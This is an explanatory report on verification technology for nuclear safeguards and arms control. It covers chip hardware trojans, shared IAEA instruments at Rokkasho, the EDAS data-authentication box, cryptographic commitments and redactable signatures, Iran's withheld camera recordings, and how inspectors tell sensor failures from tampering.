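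A simple counter with upper and lower alarm limits can make this decision. Inspectors examine the instrument under the host's supervision and test it with a trusted source at a distance they choose. During the real measurement, the host turns the mask and the inspectors start the counter. The inspectors see only whether an alarm has tripped. Sandia demonstrated the procedure with sources that moved in circles. Matching pairs had radii of 5, 10 or 15 centimetres, while in the mismatched pairs one circle was 2 centimetres wider. The results agreed with the researchers' predictions.

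This leaves very little electronics to authenticate, but the inspector learns only that two objects match, and at least one of them must already be a trusted warhead. Hiding the counts may still be necessary, because small fluctuations could reveal design information if somebody saved the data from many repeated measurements.

### Changes made while a chip is in production

Most chip designers send their layouts to a separate company, called a foundry, for manufacture. The layouts consist largely of standard cells, small blocks that each perform one logical operation. Someone who can edit the layout file before production can swap one cell for another of the same size. To look for such a change, a laboratory grinds or etches the chip away and photographs it with an electron microscope. This usually destroys the chip, so examiners can usually check only samples, not the chip that goes into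 use.

Inspectors who examine a chip under a microscope may still see nothing wrong. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied published microscope images of four chips, with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. In every chip they found cells that perform different operations but look identical or nearly identical. Most were pairs in which one cell gives the opposite output of the other. The problem was worst at 28 nanometres, and the most advanced chips today have much smaller features.

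The researchers averaged many images of each cell type to remove noise and concluded that the resemblance comes mainly from the cell designs, so better image quality alone may not solve the problem. To show the danger, they designed a back door for an open-source processor that would give an attacker privileged access without being detected by this kind of inspection.

They also propose that designers identify the look-alike cells in advance and avoid them, with little effect on the chip's size or speed. A jointly designed treaty chip could follow that rule. But the study assumes an honest designer and an attacker who can only exchange standard cells, and a host state may control both the designer and the foundry. It could change the doping, the traces of impurities that make a transistor conduct as it should, while leaving the visible pattern intact. Special microscopy can reveal some of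 these changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole chip. They consider no practical defence feasible against an attacker with no restrictions.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys a wider range of threats, from design to manufacture, and similarly concludes that no single technique gives sufficient protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) summarises this finding as applying to a highly capable adversary. The attack routes it lists include malicious circuit blocks bought from another company, changes to doping, and the substitution of one piece of silicon for another inside the package, none of which a software update can repair.

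### Simple devices and combined checks

Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, with the most effort on the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. They also recommend having neutral third parties verify chips and letting companies share production data without revealing trade secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an auditing framework whose strictest level includes destructive tests of hardware samples. The framework's designers call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

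Combining checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss 30 percent of alterations independently, together they miss 2.7 percent. But changing a chip's doping does not affect its photograph, X-ray or firmware hash, so combining those three checks does not help against a host that uses this method. Buying chips anonymously or using chips made before the treaty complements these checks better, because neither depends on finding the alteration.

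Inspection favours simple devices wherever the task allows them. Examiners can read 4,000 bytes of code or test a counter, and a host has fewer places to hide anything. Simple devices are well suited to pass-or-fail warhead measurements. An unattended sensor needs more, since it has to sign data, protect a key and keep time for years. Its designers can still keep the measuring circuit simple and put the signing in a separate module, so that a flaw in the more complex signing module cannot affect the measurement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes a related case for keeping verification hardware separate from AI chips, whose security is hard to improve without disrupting their production.

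The signing chip would remain the hardest part to inspect. Simmons's borehole design reduced the need to inspect it by giving each party its own signing unit, and Cankaya and colleagues also avoid any processor that both sides must trust.

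## Sharing instruments and data with the host

Examining a device for hidden functions takes so long that inspectors have good reason to ask whether they need their own device. A nuclear plant's operator already weighs cylinders, measures liquid levels in tanks and reads the bar codes on containers. The IAEA can sometimes rely on the same instruments, an arrangement it calls joint use.

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement requires it to make full use of the state's own accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication. Cost is another reason to share. Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards*, point out that the agency has more facilities to monitor but its budget has not risen in proportion, and that many new plants are large and automated and need more precise instruments. State and regional inspectorates, such as the European Union's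 Euratom, need much of the same data. Sharing also means fewer instruments in radioactive areas, so technicians and inspectors receive smaller doses.

The main risk of sharing instruments is that the IAEA's conclusions will not be independent of the operator. If an operator's scale reads 2 percent high and the IAEA takes its data from the same scale, the operator's declaration and the IAEA's reading will match, whether the error is accidental or deliberate. An operator that works with an instrument every day also learns how sensitive it is and where it fails. The concern dates back to at least 1989, when Sonnier, Mangan and colleagues wrote in *Authentication of Operator-Designed Monitoring Systems* that operators had recently offered the IAEA systems of their own design, and asked how the agency could authenticate the information from them.

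### What a joint-use arrangement requires

Tolk and Zendel set out the IAEA's conditions for joint use. The Deputy Director General who heads the safeguards department must approve each arrangement. The agency analyses every instrument's vulnerabilities before authorising it, and joint use requires a second analysis of the system as the partners will use it. The second analysis is needed because sharing changes what the host can learn. A detector may be hard to deceive when only the IAEA sees its readings, but much easier once the operator can watch them change while moving shielding.

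The shared equipment stays under IAEA seals or common seals, and the partner cannot open it unless the IAEA is present. If a plant needs a shared scale to release a cylinder and the scale fails on a Saturday night, the operator's technicians have to wait for an inspector. Tolk and colleagues warn that authentication can disrupt the plant because it gives IAEA staff access to equipment and restricts the operator's access. The partners therefore need to agree beforehand how to handle calibration and routine maintenance. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) recommends instruments with modules that an inspector can swap, with spares kept on site. The instruments should also report their own faults in enough detail for technicians at headquarters to talk an inspector through a repair.

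The IAEA must approve and install every upgrade and software patch itself. Otherwise, an operator could pass a thorough inspection and add a hidden switch in the next update. A known security flaw may therefore stay open until the agency has examined the fix.

Equipment that falls short of these conditions can still be useful. The partners may agree on extra measures to make up for a weakness, or the IAEA may use untrusted operator data only to check whether other evidence is consistent. According to *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), the IAEA used operator data this way at a small German reprocessing plant that ran from 1971 to 1990. Inspectors copied events by hand from the paper charts of 25 tanks and used this information several times to resolve discrepancies. Nobody had authenticated the charts, but falsifying them would have taken great effort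 because the operator would have had to coordinate many recorders by hand. Computers have weakened this protection because a program could generate consistent false records for every tank.

The IAEA can also let the host handle a device without giving it control of the device's record. IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* explains that operators and national authorities may attach and detach the agency's electronic seals themselves. This lets the operator open a store without waiting for an inspector to arrive. Inspectors later compare the times in the seal's record with the operator's declared activities.

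### Rokkasho

The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan is the largest test of joint use so far. At its design capacity, it would reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year and separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium. The IAEA considers 8 kilograms of plutonium enough for a nuclear weapon, so an error of 0.1 percent in a year's accounts could hide the loss of that much. Measurements of the plutonium alone could not reliably detect such a loss in time. The IAEA therefore also monitors how material moves through the plant, to check that the operator is running it as declared.

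This takes more than 50 measurement and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. Johnson and Ehinger judge that the IAEA could not afford them alone, so the Japanese government and the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), had to share the cost. A forum of more than 50 experts from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA had considered the problem between 1988 and 1992. It preferred independent instruments, but accepted that limited money and space would sometimes force inspectors to use the operator's, and called for proper authentication in those cases.

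The list of installed systems in Ehinger and Johnson's report shows how the parties divided the work. These are some examples:

| What the plant measures | Who uses the instrument | Where the inspectors' data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Solution in the 12 most important tanks | IAEA and state | Inspectors' own pressure sensors |
| Solution in 80 less important tanks | IAEA, state and operator | Signals split from the operator's sensors |
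| Plutonium in glove boxes | IAEA, state and operator | 142 shared neutron detectors |
| Plutonium in low-level waste drums | IAEA and state | A gamma-ray spectrometer separate from the operator's system |
| Uranium product in bottles | IAEA only | Portable IAEA scale and detector |

The inspectors' sensors on the 12 most important tanks measure volume to within 0.05 percent. They connect to air lines that already run into each tank, so nobody had to cut new openings in a highly radioactive vessel. On the other 80 tanks, the inspectors receive a copy of the operator's sensor signal. If the operator rigged one of those sensors, every party would get the same false reading. But the inspectors' software compares the volume that leaves one tank with the volume that arrives in the next, so the operator would have to falsify several sensors consistently.

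Inspectors also take samples through the operator's own equipment, because building a second set of sampling lines through the shielding would have been very difficult. The equipment draws solution from a tank into a small vial and sends the vial through a pneumatic tube. The IAEA added a system that tracks each vial from the inspectors' laboratory to the sampling bench and back, and checks that the bench still draws from the declared tank.

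The IAEA shares many of the instruments at Rokkasho only with the Japanese state inspectorate. This saves money, but the inspectorate belongs to the host government. Johnson and Ehinger therefore say the IAEA must have assurance that the state cannot use its knowledge of the systems and their data to help the operator defeat safeguards.

Most of the joint-use systems had few or no authentication features when engineers installed them, and adding them later raised the total cost significantly. The IAEA had not been ready to specify its needs when the operator first supplied the design, and the operator's contracts made changes difficult. The inspectors had planned to share the operator's instrument for measuring waste drums, but dropped the plan because they could not justify the cost of authenticating it.

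Ehinger and Johnson conclude that it might have been cheaper and more practical for the IAEA to own and control the equipment. They strongly recommend that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have independent instruments wherever possible, though they accept that lack of space will always force some sharing. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, a paper from JNFL and the US company Orano Federal Services, describes how JNFL, the operator, adopted signal splitting to reduce installation and maintenance costs. Sharing an instrument saves hardware, but the saving may not be worthwhile if engineers later have to rebuild the instrument so that the IAEA can trust it.

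J-MOX, a fuel plant under construction on the same site, will show whether earlier planning helps. *J-MOX Project* (Chew, Emmer and colleagues) describes plans for more than 20 unattended measurement systems and more than 50 cameras, with ownership split among the IAEA, the state and JNFL. A joint committee reviews the requirements, designs, test plans and results for shared equipment, each before the next stage begins. One of the operator's systems will measure material left in glove boxes. During construction, the IAEA was still working out how to split that system's signals securely and authenticate them.

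The same project shows how closely an inspector and a host can depend on each other. In January 2024 an expert who had worked on J-MOX at JNFL joined the IAEA, at Japan's expense, to help review drawings and technical documents. Chew and colleagues value his help in preventing misunderstandings. The arrangement seems reasonable for a complicated plant with documents in two languages, but it increases the need for someone without ties to the operator to test the finished equipment.

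### Copying a signal without disturbing it

Splitting a signal can worry the operator as much as the inspector. A badly made splitter could weaken the signal or feed electrical noise into a control system, and an inspector might use it to send false commands. US and Euratom engineers began planning a safer method in 2006. Their Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) is a small junction box that fits into the cable between an operator's instrument and the computer that reads it. According to Thomas and Hymel (2016), in *AS41*, the original version used simple splitters, and the later design keeps the box from interfering with the operator's line.

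Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues list each side's requirements in *Enhanced Data Authentication System*. The inspector wants an exact and complete copy of the operator's signal, proof of where it came from, protection from eavesdroppers and enough information to interpret it. The operator wants its signal to remain unchanged, even if the box that copies it fails, and wants the right to remove the box from the line at any time. It must also be sure that an inspector cannot send anything back through the box.

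Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*, explain how the box meets most of these requirements:

1. The operator's signal runs straight through the box on continuous conductors, so it gets through even when the box has no power.
2. A side connection carries a copy through a resistor. If the electronics behind the resistor short-circuit, the operator's computer can still read the signal.
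3. The copy crosses an insulating barrier that passes data in one direction only. A separate isolated supply keeps power surges from crossing.
4. A small commercial computer collects the copied data into packets and adds the time.
5. The computer signs and encrypts each packet and sends it to the inspector's computer.
6. Between packets, it sends signed state-of-health messages to show that it is still running.

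The box has to divide the data into packets without interpreting it. A bar code scanner sends a short burst and then nothing for an hour, while a laser rangefinder may send data continuously. EDAS therefore closes a packet when it reaches a set size or when a timer runs out. If the timer is too short, a bar code may be split across two packets, but the inspector's computer can reassemble the original stream.

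An exact copy of a message can still mislead an inspector who interprets it differently from the operator. For example, the operator could secretly configure its control system so that "on" means off. The inspector would then receive a correctly signed "on" and draw the wrong conclusion. The inspector therefore has to compare the messages with what happens in the plant, at least when the system is installed.

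The requirement not to interfere also makes errors harder to correct. *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* describes a rare fault in which the clocks of the instrument and the EDAS box drift apart and the box misreads a bit. In the standard code for text, P is 01010000 and Q is 01010001, so one wrong bit could change the identity recorded for a cylinder. Some communication systems correct such errors by having the sender repeat the damaged message, but EDAS can only receive data and cannot request a repeat. The engineers never saw the error in months of testing, but an inspector would still be wise to confirm an unexpected bar code with a camera before calling it a violation.

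### The Springfields trial

From March to November 2015, Euratom and Sandia tried two of the boxes at Westinghouse's Springfields nuclear fuel plant in England. Cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, which the plant makes into fuel, enter and leave through a portal with a bar code scanner and a scale. One box copied the scanner's signal and the other the scale's.

The boxes recorded 698 bar code events and 663 weighings. Thomas, Hymel and colleagues (2017) compared these with the operator's records in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* and found that the boxes had copied all the data correctly. Euratom called the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with the plant. With no errors in 1,361 events, the true error rate is probably below about 0.2 percent. However, the operator was honest, so the comparison tested how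 accurately the boxes copied data, not how well they would resist deception by a host.

The position of the second box limited what its data could prove. The scale continuously sends weight readings to a terminal, which passes one on only when the plant's system requests it. Euratom and the operator agreed to put the box after the terminal. A dishonest operator could have changed the terminal's settings, or put a cylinder on the scale without requesting a reading, and the box's data would have shown nothing unusual. A box between the scale and the terminal would have received every reading but produced far more data.

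Combining the two signals reveals more than either does alone. If a cylinder arrives weighing 2,900 kilograms and its bar code is scanned again when it leaves three weeks later at 650 kilograms, the inspector can conclude that the plant took in 2,250 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride. Over several months, the inspector could estimate how much the plant processes and which cylinders are inside. This information is useful for safeguards, but a competitor might also want it. The operator therefore has to consider what all the boxes reveal together before it approves each one.

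Hymel and Thomas list the faults that the trial exposed:

- **The clock lost the time whenever the power failed.** Inspectors match a bar code to a weighing by time, so a wrong clock could attach a weight to the wrong cylinder.
- **The box did not notice a disconnected cable.** An operator could unplug both ends and join them together, as its right to bypass the box allowed. The box would then keep reporting that it was healthy while the plant's data went past it.
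- **The box did not monitor unused wires in the cable.** A host might move a signal onto one of these wires and leave the inspector listening to a silent one.
- **The private key had no tamper-indicating enclosure.** A plain plastic case was its only protection.

The engineers also wanted to improve the cryptography. In the earlier prototype, the box sent its public key to the inspector's computer each time it connected, so a host could have substituted its own key unless the inspector had recorded the box's key during installation.

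The third-generation box, with the key-erasing tamper circuit, has a clock accurate to five parts per million, or about 13 seconds a month. The prototype's listed costs come to about $370 per box for a batch of ten, including $150 for the enclosure. The box sends one type of message when someone disconnects a cable and another when a signal appears on an unused wire. The operator can still bypass the box, but can no longer do so unnoticed. The two sides therefore need a rule for reporting planned bypasses, so that an inspector can tell maintenance from an attempt to hide something.

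None of these changes protects the cable between the instrument and the box, so the designers recommend placing the box as close to the sensor as possible. Thomas (2016), in *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context*, describes EDAS as a complement to independent instruments, not a replacement. EDAS could provide data from cranes or scales where a second instrument would not fit, or help inspectors understand an odd reading from their own equipment. It could also monitor the configuration port of the inspector's own instrument to reveal attempts to change its settings or firmware.

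Sandia applied for a patent in 2017 and was looking for a company to make the box. Finch and colleagues later suggested joint use in plants that seal spent fuel into canisters for permanent burial. The cranes and vehicles there already record each item's weight and movement, and these data are unlikely to be secret. The inspector needs good records from such a plant because nobody can check the fuel again once it is underground.

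### Declaring before seeing the reading

Even if the inspector can trust the readings, the host may gain an advantage by seeing them too early. Suppose the host declares 100 kg of material but has removed 1 kg, so only 99 kg remain. The inspector's instrument has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg, and the inspector raises an alarm if the declaration exceeds the reading by more than 1.5 kg.

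An honest host with 100 kg would set off the alarm about once in 740 measurements. The dishonest host sets it off when the instrument reads below 98.5 kg, which is one standard deviation below the true amount. If the error follows a bell curve, the probability of this is

P(*Z* < −1) = 0.159,

or about 16 percent. If the host does the same with twelve batches and declares each one blind, its chance of being caught at least once is 1 − 0.841¹², or about 87 percent.

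Now suppose the host sees the reading before it declares. If the instrument reads 98.7 kg, the host declares 100 kg as planned, because the difference is only 1.3 kg. If the instrument reads 98.2 kg, the host declares 99.7 kg, which makes the difference exactly 1.5 kg. By doing this every time, the host never sets off the alarm. It has to lower its declaration for only 16 percent of batches, by about a quarter of a kilogram on average, and it can blame the shortfall in its accounts on material stuck in pipes.

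The inspector can still catch this host by adding up the differences. Over twelve batches, the declarations would exceed the readings by a total of about 11.5 kg, while random errors in an honest host's batches would usually leave a total within 3.5 kg of zero. But the inspector has to wait for enough batches, and the sum does not help if the host cheats only once.

Tolk and Zendel advise the IAEA not to share a measurement until the operator has made its declaration. At Rokkasho, this rule applies to the state as well as the operator. The operator's accounting system needs to be fast, because nobody can compare results until the declaration arrives. Inspectors there verify material in the process about every ten days, so Johnson and Ehinger want the operator to be able to declare its inventory almost immediately.

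A commitment could protect both sides when they exchange figures. The inspector would send a hash of its reading, receive the host's declaration, and then reveal the reading. The host could check the hash to confirm that the inspector had not changed the reading to create a violation. The inspector would have to hash the reading together with a long random string. Otherwise, if readings between 90 and 110 kg came in steps of 0.1 kg, the host could hash all 201 possibilities and find the match before making its declaration.

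The host can still gain an advantage from readings released after a delay. Suppose the inspector's instrument always reads 0.4 kg too high. The host could discover this by comparing many released readings with its own careful measurements, then remove 0.4 kg from each batch. The declarations and readings would then agree on average, so adding up the differences would not reveal the removal. This supports the IAEA's general policy of avoiding data sharing, although almost all joint-use arrangements include some. Regular calibration against a trusted standard would also help.

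Inspectors cannot delay the operator's access to a reading it needs to run the plant. At Rokkasho, for example, the operator sees the signals from its 80 tanks immediately because they come from its own sensors. The inspectors then have to rely on information the operator cannot see in advance, such as readings from their own sensors on the most important tanks or a sample from a tank they pick at random.

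### Hiding what sets off a camera

A host can also learn from an instrument's behaviour without seeing its readings. A radiation monitor at a doorway may trigger a camera when the count passes a threshold. If the host can tell when the camera is triggered, it can find the threshold by carrying sources of different strengths through the door. By halving the range with each trial, it could locate a threshold between 1 and 1,000 units to within about one unit in ten trials. It could then divide the material into portions too small to trigger the camera.

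Tolk and Zendel therefore require designers to disguise the trigger signal. If the monitor sends a message only when it detects something, the host can spot the detection by watching for traffic on the cable, even if the message is encrypted. The monitor could instead send an encrypted message of the same length every second, meaning either "take a picture" or "do nothing". The camera would also have to behave the same way in both cases, since a click, a light or a rise in power use would reveal which message it had received. A simpler solution is to take pictures at fixed intervals regardless of the radiation level and let inspectors match them to the detector's record afterwards. IAEA cameras can take a picture as often as once a second, but taking them that often gives inspectors more images to review.

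A host that receives a shared instrument's data, even in encrypted form, also knows as soon as the instrument stops working and may have time to exploit the failure before an inspector arrives. Tolk and Zendel consider this especially serious for seals.

### Letting the host remove secret details

In warhead monitoring, the host may need to see the data before the inspector does, because a sensor might record a serial number or a movement that the treaty does not entitle the inspector to know about. The Red Box that Benz and colleagues designed therefore sends its signed data to the host first, so the host can remove such details before forwarding the rest. The parties can also add or remove sensors later.

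An ordinary signature would fail as soon as the host removed a single character. A redactable signature avoids this, and it can work as follows. Suppose a record has five fields: the time, the sensor's name, a radiation count, the state of a door and a four-digit serial number. The box combines each field with its own random string *s* and hashes the result:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*s*ᵢ, fieldᵢ).

It then signs the list of five hashes. To remove the serial number, the host deletes that field and its random string but leaves *h*₅ in place. The inspector computes the other four hashes from the fields it received, adds *h*₅ to the list and checks the signature. The signature is still valid, so the inspector knows that the four visible fields are genuine and that the host removed the fifth. If the host had replaced a field's contents instead, the signature would be invalid.

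As with the committed reading, the random strings prevent guessing, since the inspector could otherwise hash all 10,000 possible serial numbers. The host also has to know that the strings are random. If the inspector built the box, the inspector could have programmed it to choose strings that the inspector can predict, which would make every deleted field readable. The host could prevent this other kind of hidden channel by supplying the random strings itself.

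The agreed list of removable fields might include the serial number but not the radiation count or the door state. The remaining hash helps enforce the list because it commits the host to the original contents. If the inspector objected to a deletion, the host could show the field and its random string to an arbiter that both sides trusted. The arbiter could confirm that they matched *h*₅ and decide whether the list allowed the deletion.

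The host could also withhold a whole record, so each record must include a sequence number that the host may not remove, which makes gaps detectable. A deadline for forwarding each record would limit the time the host has to prepare an explanation for a suspicious reading.

Host review also lets the host see the readings early, which delayed release is meant to prevent. In the example with 100 kg of material, a host that reviewed the data first could adjust its declaration and avoid the alarm every time. The Red Box would therefore have to hold each reading until the host had submitted its declaration, or at least a hash of it. The host could then remove what the agreement allowed but could no longer change its declaration.

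## False scenes, missing data and ambiguous faults

A host that can neither forge a reading nor see it early can still stage what the sensor measures or stop it from measuring. *Spent Fuel NDA Project* (Baldwin, 2014) considers such staging for instruments that would measure spent fuel assemblies under water, shortly before a plant packs them for permanent burial. To trust a neutron count, the inspector has to know which assembly is in the instrument, whether anyone has altered the assembly, its exact position and how the instrument is set up. The inspector also has to know that nothing nearby is adding or blocking radiation. The amount of boron in the pool water also affects the count.

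Signatures solve none of these problems. They also don't help if the host feeds false pulses into the detector's cable, because the system then signs false data, which Baldwin calls "digitally-signed garbage."

### Measuring with and without a known source

Some of these instruments shine neutrons from a source of known strength into the fuel. The neutrons split atoms there and release more neutrons, so the increase in the count depends on how much fissile material the assembly holds. Baldwin recommends four measurements of each assembly. With invented numbers, in counts per second, they might give:

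| | No assembly | Assembly in place |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 5 | 1,000 |
| Source in place | 400 | 1,520 |

If we ignore the source neutrons that the assembly absorbs or scatters, the extra fissions account for

1,520 − 1,000 − 400 + 5 = 125 counts per second.

A second source hidden nearby would add the same amount to all four numbers, so its effect would cancel out. To change the result, the host would have to move something between measurements, which cameras and position sensors could detect. The measurement with the source alone also checks the detector and the water, because the inspector knows it should give about 400.

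Between assemblies, Baldwin would keep the instrument running and automatically expose it to a reference source whenever the natural signal is low. If a secret coin toss decided each hour whether to expose the source, a host playing back a recording of a quiet pool would have about one chance in a million of matching the pattern of exposures over 20 hours. The Sarov observers relied on unpredictability too when they handed over baggage tags to appear in that day's film.

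A reference source tests only the space between itself and the detector. If the source were fixed to the detector's casing, the detector would pass the test even with a lead plate between the casing and the fuel. The source should therefore sit on the far side of whatever the inspector wants to measure. In one IAEA monitor for uranium enrichment plants, for example, a small cadmium source shines through the pipe that carries the enriched gas. The monitor calculates how much uranium is in the pipe from the gas pressure and the amount of radiation lost, and uses gamma rays from the gas to measure how much of that uranium is uranium-235. A plate slipped in front of the detector would weaken the rays from both the gas and the cadmium, and would probably make the pipe appear to hold more gas than its pressure allows.

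### Sensors of different kinds

Lead blocks gamma rays well but lets most neutrons through, so detecting both makes simple shielding less effective. The IAEA's fuel monitors record both at successive points between a reactor and its storage pond, usually with cameras along the route. Its monitors for storage silos use two gamma detectors at different heights, and the order in which they respond shows which way the fuel is moving.

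The IAEA's measurements of plutonium canisters show how much such a combination can detect. A neutron counter and three germanium gamma-ray detectors together measure the mass of plutonium in a canister holding 5 to 16 kilograms to within 0.85 percent. For 10 kilograms that is 85 grams, so a missing 500 grams would be almost six times the uncertainty. If the host replaced the missing plutonium with uranium, the weight would be right but the neutron count would be too low. Plutonium with more of the isotope plutonium-240 would bring the count back up, but the germanium detectors would then show the wrong mix of isotopes. The 0.85 percent figure comes from measuring genuine material. It sets the smallest loss the inspector could hope to notice, but does not show how often the system would catch a host trying to deceive it.

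Physical laws provide another check. The IAEA monitors the power of some research reactors by measuring the flow and temperature of the cooling water. If 100 kilograms of water pass through each second and come out 10 °C warmer, the reactor is producing

100 × 4.18 × 10 = 4,180 kilowatts,

where 4.18 is the energy in kilojoules that warms a kilogram of water by one degree. An operator that declared 2,000 kilowatts would have to explain where the rest of the heat came from. The method suits research reactors because their operators can rearrange the core, which changes the radiation at a detector. A host could still send some of the water around the flow meter through a hidden pipe. The IAEA has a laser scanner that compares pipework with an earlier scan to within millimetres, and uses it particularly for the heavily shielded rooms where operators handle radioactive material.

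All these checks need more equipment, and Baldwin points out that each additional sensor needs its own enclosure and signatures. When he wrote, none of the instruments he studied had the tamper indication needed to run unattended. Cross-checks, such as the comparison between seismic stations, also work only where the inspector has sensors.

### Iran's stored recordings

Withholding data takes much less ingenuity than staging a scene. The best-documented case is Iran's. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries let the IAEA monitor places that Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement did not cover, such as workshops that made parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran dropped its own commitments in stages, and it ended the additional monitoring on 23 February 2021 under a new law.

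The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes a temporary compromise under which the agency's equipment would keep recording for three months, but the recordings would stay in Iran. According to IranWire, Iran offered to hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions within that time, and otherwise to erase them. When the three months ended, Iran agreed to keep them for another month, then stopped answering the agency's letters about an extension, though officials indicated informally that the equipment was still running. In April 2022 an Iranian envoy told Press TV (2022), Iran's state broadcaster, that the IAEA would get the recordings only once Iran had returned to full compliance with the deal.

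Equipment that does not send its data to Vienna needs servicing at least every three months, and that deadline passed in late August 2021. Iran let inspectors service the equipment and change its storage media on 20–22 September, except at one workshop in Karaj, near Tehran. Both sides agreed to seal the media, according to the IAEA's follow-up report of the same title (September 2021).

The IAEA had four cameras at Karaj until an attack on 23 June 2021, which Iran blamed on Israel. Iran removed the cameras and showed them to inspectors in September. One was destroyed, one was badly damaged and two looked intact. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. The inspectors recovered storage media from the other three cameras and sealed the media without examining them. An Iranian official said the attack had destroyed the missing memory, according to Press TV's *Iran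 official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021). Asked whether the attack could explain the loss, IAEA head Rafael Grossi replied, "We have doubts about that," according to AFP's *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data* (2021). Either the explosion or someone who wanted to hide the recordings could have destroyed the memory, and the camera's remains could not show which.

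The IAEA installed new cameras at Karaj in December 2021, but could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the gap before then. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) reports that on 8 June 2022 Iran announced the removal of 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor and a flow meter, saying they went beyond its safeguards agreement. Around 40 other cameras stayed in place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022).

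### What the recordings could restore

If Iran had released the sealed recordings, the IAEA could have used them to check Iran's declarations for the period when the cameras were running. It could have used signatures to check that the images were genuine and record numbers to check whether any were missing. But the IAEA said in September 2022 that it would first have to establish that the data were complete and accurate, and that it would need additional safeguards measures even if Iran supplied all its own records. Reviewing the images would also take time. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022), a US research group, put the backlog at about a year and a half of footage.

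The recordings could not show what happened at Karaj while it had no cameras, or at any of the sites after June 2022. The IAEA thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks. If a workshop could make 10 centrifuge rotors a day, a 28-day gap would leave up to 280 unaccounted for, and the roughly 1,100 days between the removal of the cameras and the first strikes on Iran in June 2025 would leave up to about 11,000. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that by September 2025 the agency had concluded it could never restore its knowledge of Iran's centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

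Sending an encrypted copy of each camera's recordings to Vienna, while Iran kept the decryption key, could have prevented some of the loss. The destroyed camera's images from before the attack would have survived, and Iran could still have decided when to release them. If Iran did not want even encrypted images to leave the country, the cameras could have sent a signed hash every hour. The hashes would not have restored lost images, but they would have shown how long each camera kept recording. Neither method would have helped after the cameras were removed.

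### The position since the 2025 strikes

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for their safety, so the gap in inspections was not initially Iran's decision. On 2 July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The two sides agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's governing board passed a resolution asking for reports on Iran's uranium. By then inspectors had visited some of the 13 facilities the strikes had left undamaged, according to Israel National News.

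Iran told the IAEA in a February 2026 letter that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), published in June, lists one site its inspectors could visit in the latest reporting period, the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In November Iran's envoy replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran also complained about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press, and stressed that the IAEA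 must keep what it learns confidential. Any host would worry that readings might help an enemy choose targets.

The gap now covers uranium as well as centrifuges. Inspectors can at least measure uranium again if Iran shows it to them. Before the strikes, they had verified 432.9 of the estimated 440.9 kilograms of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. If Iran presented 400 kilograms, the IAEA would have to find out whether the rest was under rubble or somewhere else. The IAEA also has no baseline for a newer enrichment plant in Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began. It still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

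### Three failures a day

Most gaps have duller causes, such as a worn-out battery or a loose connector. If a treaty used 1,000 sensors and each failed once a year on average, there would be

1,000 / 365 = 2.7 failures a day.

Even if all the failures were random and independent, seven or more would fall on the same day about eight times a year. An inspector who treated every failure as an attack would make accusations daily, and a host that wanted to switch off one sensor could hide the outage among the other failures.

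Testing before installation removes some weak units. The IAEA runs its unattended systems in Vienna for at least 90 days because they must work for about that long between visits. But a system that fails once a year on average has a 78 percent chance of getting through 90 days without a fault, so the test is better at finding manufacturing defects than at proving reliability.

State-of-health messages, the signed reports that a device sends on a fixed schedule, help the inspector work out why data are missing. A useful message gives the battery voltage, temperature, clock time, free storage, latest record number and state of the enclosure. If a device reports that it has lost mains power, then shows a falling voltage for two days and goes silent, the battery has probably run out. If it goes silent with a full battery, someone may have set off its key-erasing circuit, though a failed processor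 would look the same. The host controls the mains power, so it could have cut it deliberately to run the battery down.

*Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, lists false state-of-health information among an attacker's possible goals. A device with altered software could sign a false message, so state-of-health messages are more convincing if they include something only a working sensor could supply, such as counts from Baldwin's reference source.

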